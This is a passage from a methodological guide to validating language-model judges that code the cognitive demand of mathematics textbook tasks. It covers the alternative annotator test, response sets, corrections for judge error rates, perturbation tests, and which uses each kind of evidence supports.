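Here $\bar{d}$ is the human's average lead (0.04), $s$ is the standard deviation of the results for single tasks (0.45), and $n$ is the number of tasks. With the recommended margin of 0.2 for experts, $t$ is −3.6 and the model clearly beats C, but with the margin of 0.1 for crowd-workers, $t$ is −1.3 and the result is inconclusive. The test then repeats the comparison for A and B, correcting for multiple tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of the experts, here two of the three.

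The margin can decide whether a model passes. In experiments with ten datasets, nearly every model passed with a margin above 0.3, and nearly every model failed with a margin below 0.05. A team should choose and justify the margin in advance.

The test can't detect a bias that the experts share with the model. If all three experts had Q's habit, Q would match them on every task and pass easily. A judge that coded every task correctly would lose to each expert on 24 of the 100 tasks and tie on the rest, so it would trail by 0.24 and fail. Omar and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their newer version of the test. Detecting a shared bias requires evidence from outside the panel, such as codes from experts who trained elsewhere or observations of students working on the tasks.

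Q could also pass if the experts shared no bias. Suppose each expert is right 76 percent of the time and errs at random, as P does. On average, Q and the expert left out would win equally often, so Q would usually pass with 100 tasks and a margin of 0.2. The test counts matches but doesn't measure whether the mismatches all go in the same direction.

A different problem arises when one level dominates. A model that labelled every exercise in the routine textbook "procedures without connections" would match the experts about as often as they match each other, and would probably pass. Calderon and colleagues saw something similar when they tested scores for machine-written summaries. A small Mistral model passed on one quality, for which people had given the top score 89 percent of the time, even though the model's scores had an overall correlation of 0.12 with human scores. Calderon and colleagues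 suggest giving rare labels more weight.

The newer version by Omar and colleagues handles this better. It also works more easily than the original when different people coded different items. It draws three human codes for each item, replaces one with the model's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The model passes if the panel's disagreement (1 minus alpha) rises by significantly less than 10 percent. In the routine textbook, swapping in the model that always chooses level 2 would lower alpha from 0.39 to about 0.16. The model would fail because this drop exceeds the limit of 0.06.

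Recent models often fail too. With its best prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. On the one dataset with independently known answers, the verdicts largely matched accuracy. There, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when the human coders' alpha is below 0.2, because a model that answers at random can pass when alpha is below 0.1. The Swedish teachers who coded mathematics objectives had a kappa of 0.15 on their first attempt, so replacing one of them with a model would prove very little.

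### When more than one level is defensible

For the T-shirt task with the set-up fee, a careful expert could accept either of the top two levels. Suppose three experts would all accept both, but choose "doing mathematics" when they have to pick one. If a model codes the task as "procedures with connections", comparing it with their choices would count that as an error, even though all three would accept it.

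*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters to mark every answer they consider reasonable. The marked answers form a response set. For the TAG, a team could count a model's code as acceptable if at least half of the experts include it. The team could also ask the model for response sets and compare how often the model and the experts accept each level.

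The validation method can change which model looks best. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. In the worst case, judges selected using single forced choices performed 31 percent worse than those selected using response sets.

Response sets are hard to reconstruct after the ratings have been collected. In the early version's study of toxic comments, the data contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often people who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the most decisions consistent with the human ratings if the assumed rate was 20 percent or less, and Mistral Small did if it was 30 percent or more. Asking experts for response sets from the start makes this assumption unnecessary.

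However, even a poor model can score well if experts accept several levels for each task. If they accept two of the four levels on every task, a code chosen at random will be acceptable half the time. The team should report the average number of levels experts accept per task, and how often they accept levels on both sides of the line between low and high demand.

### Correcting the totals

If a team knows a judge's error rates, it can often correct its totals. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that epidemiologists developed in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

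$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

In the misclassification correction, $\hat{p}$ is the share that the judge reports, $q_1$ is its detection rate, and $q_0$ is the share of other tasks that it correctly leaves out. For Q, $q_0$ is 1 and $q_1$ is 0.52, so the correction raises a reported 13 percent to 25 percent.

Prediction-powered inference works differently. Experts code a random sample of the tasks, and the team adds the average gap between the experts and the judge on that sample to the judge's overall result:

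$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{M}_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar{E}_{\text{sample}} - \bar{M}_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

$\bar{M}$ is the share that the model puts at the level, and $\bar{E}$ is the experts' share. If the experts put 25 percent of the sample at the level and Q puts 13 percent there, the team adds the difference of 12 percentage points to Q's overall 13 percent and again gets 25 percent.

The two methods behave differently when a team reuses old measurements on new material. The team measured the detection rate and the 12-point gap in the table on the original collection.

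| New material | True share | Q reports | Misclassification correction | Adding the old gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 25% | 13% | 25% | 25% |
| Fewer doing-mathematics tasks, same detection rate | 5% | 2.6% | 5% | 14.6% |
| Same share, but detection falls to 30% | 25% | 7.5% | 14% | 19.5% |

The misclassification correction still works when only the mix of tasks changes, which Lee and colleagues consider its main advantage. Neither method works when the detection rate changes. That could easily happen if the new books print more diagrams or use different wording, and the change would not be visible in the model's output. Having experts code a new random sample from the new books would fix the problem for both methods.

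With such a sample, prediction-powered inference is usually the better choice for a judge as weak as Q. Suppose experts code 400 random tasks and Q codes 10,000. Prediction-powered inference gives a 95 percent interval of about 3.3 percentage points either way, compared with 4.2 for the experts' codes alone. Despite their bias, Q's codes improve precision as much as about 280 more expert codes would. The misclassification correction gives an interval of 4.9 points either way, which is worse than ignoring Q. Similarly, Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and found none accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise than human labels alone.

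The misclassification correction also extends to several levels if the team uses the full table of error rates, but it can be very noisy. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that sorted 1,000 papers into six grades, from strong reject to strong accept, with a bias toward the middle grades. Correcting with 200 labelled papers improved the estimate for "weak accept", where the true count was 250, the judge's count averaged 312 and the corrected count averaged 265. For "weak reject", the true count was 300, the judge's count averaged 322 and the corrected count averaged 280, so the correction replaced an average overestimate of 22 with an average underestimate of 20. The published standard errors imply that the corrected count typically varied by about 37 papers between runs, compared with 11 for the raw count.

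Comparisons need extra care because a judge's detection rate can differ between the groups being compared. In the earlier example of two textbooks, Q's figures for doing mathematics were 7.5 and 12 percent, while the true shares were 25 and 15 percent, because Q's detection rate differed between the books. Dividing both figures by the overall detection rate of 52 percent gives 14 and 23 percent, which nearly doubles the false gap.

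Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Two models answered biology questions, and a third judged their answers to compare their accuracy. Fiedler measured the judge's quality as its detection rate minus its false positive rate, which is zero for a judge that can't tell right answers from wrong ones. As the judge, Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. In one of the biology comparisons, applying the same judge error rates to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler advises measuring the judge's quality separately for each model under comparison, and the same advice applies to comparing textbooks.

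### Changing the task and the prompt

A model may rely on features, such as length, that happen to accompany a level but don't define it. A team can test for this by editing tasks and checking whether the codes change when they should. Researchers rarely test human coders this way, partly because a person would remember the first version.

Some edits should keep the task at the same level. For example, the team can replace the light bulbs with batteries, shorten a long story, or add the words "explain the procedure" to a routine exercise. Other edits should change the level with as little rewording as possible. Replacing 1/2 with 3/8 turns the memorization task about decimals into a procedural one, and deleting the instruction to set up a proportion turns the third-level light-bulb task into something close to the fourth-level one. Experts need to confirm the level of each new version without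 knowing whether the team meant to change it.

The team needs both kinds of edit because a model that gives every task the same code will pass every test of harmless rewording, and one that changes its code after any edit will pass many tests in which the level should change. Running the unedited tasks twice also helps. If 4 percent of codes change between identical runs and 10 percent change after harmless rewording, the wording accounts for only about six points. Fifty pairs give a rough answer, since three unwanted changes in 50 are compatible with a true rate from 2 to 16 percent.

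The team also needs to test how much the results depend on the prompt, for example by writing five equivalent versions of the instructions, some of which list the levels in reverse order. If the reported share of tasks rated "doing mathematics" ranges from 8 to 18 percent across these versions, an interval based on one prompt is much too narrow.

After every model update, the team should rerun a fixed set of tasks and compare each new code with the earlier one. If the provider doesn't announce updates, the team has to do this on a schedule. When more codes change than in an ordinary rerun, the old error rates no longer apply, and the team has to measure them again before correcting any totals.

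### Matching the evidence to the use

| Use | Evidence that would support it | Would Judge Q do? |
|---|---|---|
| Screening, where a person reviews what the model selects | Few misses in a random sample of the tasks it rejected | Yes, for separating low from high demand |
| Averages over many tasks | A random expert-coded sample of the same material, and a corrected total with its interval | Yes, after correction |
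| Rankings of textbooks or schools | Error rates measured separately in each group | Only if its detection rates are similar or the team corrects each group separately |
| Single high-stakes decisions | A very low error rate for each code the model assigns, and a person who can overrule it | No |

A model can make many errors and still be useful for screening if the errors go in the right direction. A teacher who uses only Q's "doing mathematics" label to find such tasks in the routine textbook will miss about half of them. But if the teacher reads every task that Q places at either of the top two levels, they will read 15 tasks out of every 100, including all five doing-mathematics tasks.

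A team that needs only a ranking can replace the scores with ranks before running the alternative annotator test. The team still needs expert codes from each textbook, because using ranks doesn't remove a bias that affects one book more than another.

A decision about one student or one teacher can't rely on errors cancelling out. When the four levels are equally common, about a third of the tasks that Q labels "procedures with connections" should be labeled "doing mathematics", even though Q's weighted kappa of 0.88 is well above the 0.70 minimum that testing programs use. To show with 95 percent confidence that a given code is wrong less than 5 percent of the time, a team needs to check 59 randomly chosen tasks with that code and find no errors, or 299 to show that it is wrong less than 1 percent of the time.

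Passing the alternative annotator test isn't enough for such decisions either. It supports replacing one coder, but important decisions often rest on two coders and someone who settles their disagreements. In the earlier example, where each coder correctly told low from high demand 76 percent of the time, that process was right 94 percent of the time if the coders' errors were independent. A model as good as one of those coders would make four times as many errors as the process it replaced.
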